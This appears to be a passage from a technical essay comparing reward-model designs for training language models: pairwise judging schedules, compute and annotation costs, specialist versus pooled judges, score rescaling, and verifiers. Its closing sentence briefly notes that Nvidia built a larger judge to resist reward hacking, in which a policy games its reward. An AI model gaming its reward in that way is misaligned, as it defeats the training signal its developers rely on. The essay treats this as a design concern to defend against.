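A small judge may not need to reason. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares 4-billion-parameter judges used to train a policy of the same size. The policy reached a peak rating of 961 with a trained judge that answered directly, compared with 803 with a trained judge that reasoned first. Among off-the-shelf judges, the reasoning version led to the higher peak. The policy trained with the trained reasoning judge later fell to 501, while the one trained with the off-the-shelf reasoning judge was at 542 at the same step. These results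 come from one size of judge and policy, so they may not hold for larger judges.

### How many comparisons each prompt needs

A judge that compares two answers at a time needs a schedule of which pairs to compare. Comparing every pair of $n$ answers to a prompt takes $n(n-1)/2$ judgements, or 120 for 16 answers. The table gives the number of judgements for 128 prompts, the batch size in both *Nemotron 3 Nano* and *Nemotron-Cascade 2*.

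| Schedule for 16 answers | Judgements per prompt | Judgements for 128 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 120 | 15,360 |
| Swiss-style rounds | 48 | 6,144 |
| Circular | 16 | 2,048 |
| Each answer against a fixed reference | 16 | 2,048 |

*Nemotron 3 Nano* uses the circular schedule because comparing all pairs would take too much compute. The judge compares the first answer with the second, the second with the third, and so on, then compares the last with the first. Each answer appears once in each position, which reduces the effect of any preference for the answer shown first. An answer's reward is the average of its helpfulness scores from its two comparisons.

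When both answers in a comparison have the same helpfulness score, the developers use the judge's ranking from 1 to 6 to separate them. For a ranking $k$, they add $3.5-k$ to the first answer's score and $k-3.5$ to the second's. For example, if both answers score 4 and the ranking is 2, their new scores are 5.5 and 2.5.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* compares all pairs, with the stated aim of getting a high-quality training signal. Each answer receives 15 judgements, instead of the 2 it would get under the circular schedule. If the errors in these judgements were independent, 7.5 times as many judgements would reduce the standard error of an answer's average score by a factor of $\sqrt{15/2} \approx 2.7$. The gain is probably smaller, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes about the same answer. The stage ran for only about 30 steps, which makes the larger number of judgements more manageable,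 but the total is still about 461,000, compared with 61,000 for the circular schedule.

Nemotron 3.5 Super's chat training compares each answer with one fixed response from Google's Gemma 4 31B. This takes as many judgements as the circular schedule, but the judge can score each answer without waiting for the policy to finish another. However, the scores may bunch together once most of the policy's answers clearly beat the reference. Nvidia doesn't explain why it changed the schedule.

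*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a study of software agents, schedules comparisons between attempts like a Swiss chess tournament. For $n \ge 5$ attempts, it uses at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 2$ rounds, with each attempt in no more than one comparison per round. A weighted Bradley–Terry model then turns the results into scores. Comparing every pair would take 28 comparisons for eight attempts and 120 for 16, while this schedule takes at most 20 and 48. It saves almost nothing below seven attempts, but the savings grow as attempts are added.

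Under each of these schedules, a pooled judge and a set of specialists make the same number of judgements as long as one judge handles each prompt. If a prompt concerns both code and safety and two specialists judge each pair, the number doubles. When all pairs are compared, it rises from 120 to 240 for a single prompt.

### Annotators and retraining

Expert labels are expensive under either design. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions worked on HelpSteer3, making over 121,000 judgements, at least three for each pair. A pooled model trained on the same pairs needs the same annotators. Specialists become more expensive if they need more pairs to reach the same accuracy.

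The data also needs to be updated as the policy changes. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes adding recently collected human preferences to the judge's training data, and the training mix for Nemotron 3.5 Super's chat teacher also includes newly collected preferences. With four specialists, the developer has to notice when each one is out of date relative to the policy's current answers.

A specialist design lets the developer update one domain without retraining the others, though this saves less computation than one might expect. On average, a HelpSteer3 conversation has 2,638 characters before the answers and 1,695 in each answer. At about four characters per token and six operations per parameter per token, one pass through all the pairs with a 70B scalar model takes about $3.7 \times 10^{19}$ operations. That is only as much as scoring 16 of the training steps described above. Retraining on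 the code pairs alone takes about $1.0 \times 10^{19}$ and saves the equivalent of 12 steps. A reinforcement learning run often has a hundred steps or more, so the cost of serving a scalar model soon exceeds the cost of training it. (Generative judges cost more to train, since they have to write out judgements during training.)

The greater benefit of separate specialists is avoiding unwanted changes in other domains. New code data can make a pooled model worse at judging safety, just as adding multilingual pairs lowered the HelpSteer3 model's accuracy on knowledge questions. The developer then has to rebalance the training data and retest every domain. Updating a code specialist doesn't change the safety specialist's weights, so it affects safety prompts only when the router mistakenly sends them to the code specialist. If that happens to 1% of safety prompts and the new code specialist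 is 10 points worse on safety than the old one, overall safety accuracy falls by 0.1 points.

### Keeping the scores and the router in order

Retraining can change a specialist's zero point and spread, so its prompts may start to push the policy harder or more weakly than before. One correction is to score a fixed set of answers and rescale:

$$r' = \frac{r - \mu_d}{\sigma_d}$$

Here $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of domain $d$'s scores on that set. The set should resemble the policy's current answers, so it also goes out of date as the policy changes.

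The training algorithm can make it unnecessary to rescale the specialists' scores. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* uses the form of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation. When one specialist scores the whole group, this removes differences between specialists in the average and spread of their scores. Rescaling is still necessary for rules with a threshold, like Llama 2's, and for filters that compare answers to different prompts.

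The router needs its own tests. With four specialists and four domains, the developer has 16 accuracies to measure, compared with four for a pooled model. Rough estimates are enough for the 12 off-domain accuracies if routing errors are rare. The developer also needs labelled prompts that belong to two domains or to none, and has to repeat the test when users start asking new kinds of questions. Most of this work is unnecessary if the training datasets are already labelled by domain.

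### How much verifiers take out of the choice

If a batch is 60% maths, 20% code, 10% chat and 10% safety, and verifiers handle all the maths and code, only 1,638 of the 8,192 answers still need a learned reward. A 70B scalar model would score them with about $4.6 \times 10^{17}$ operations, a fifth of the original total. The developer could use one reward model for both chat and safety, which takes 140 GB of memory, or one for each, which takes 280 GB.

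Verifiers also take time and hardware to run. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports that testing 2,048 programs takes 427 seconds on 384 processor cores, or about 80 core-seconds per program. At the rate assumed earlier, a 70B scalar model on eight GPUs could score as many 2,000-token answers in about three minutes, so tests are not always faster than a reward model. But tests check whether the program works, and they run on ordinary processors that cost much less than GPUs. *Nemotron 3 Nano* limits each coding problem to 50 tests to save time.

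Slow verifiers cause the same load problem as heavily used specialists. *Nemotron 3 Super* has a separate training stage for software engineering because those tasks take so much longer that they would hold up the others. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* combines science questions, tool use and structured output in one stage, partly because answers in all three take about the same time to generate and check. Its developers also saw no loss of accuracy from training on the three together.

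Some technical tasks have no usable verifier. Most of the code-repair problems in one stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* lacked a working environment for running tests, so the developers used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a general-purpose model, to evaluate the repairs. Training on its judgements raised the policy's score on real software problems from 41.9% to 44.3% with the same simple repair method, and from 49.8% to 50.8% when it worked as an agent. The second gain may be noise. The report doesn't test whether a specialist trained on code preferences would have done better.

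### What developers do now, and the reasons they give

Nvidia's recent reports describe training with many verifiers and one trained preference judge. *Nemotron 3 Super* used its judge throughout the main reinforcement learning stage, which had 21 task environments, and again in a final stage on preferences alone. The developers gave the judge written principles to guide the policy's behaviour on subjects such as safety and the model's identity. A judge takes up memory for as long as it is in use, so four specialists would each have occupied hardware for most of the run.

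Nvidia also reuses its judges, which spreads the cost of data and training over several policies. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB*, for example, reuses the Ultra judge. Nvidia has released the 235-billion-parameter judges from the Nano and Super projects, so other developers can start from them. But a shared judge's blind spots affect every policy trained with it.

DeepSeek's R1 used separate learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. Olmo 3 used no trained preference model for chat. Both used programs to check much of their maths and code, so neither needed a specialist learned reward model for those answers.

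Developers say they made some choices to save resources, as Nvidia did for the circular schedule and the Ultra judge's shorter reasoning. The instruction-following stage in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* uses no reward model because the developers wanted to avoid the extra computation and expected later stages to reverse any drop in how much people liked the answers.

Nvidia doesn't give cost as its reason for using one preference judge instead of several. Memory and simpler operation are plausible explanations, but Nvidia trained specialist teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra, so it evidently has the resources for specialists when it wants them. It built the larger Ultra judge to resist reward hacking, and it doesn't report testing specialist judges against a shared one.
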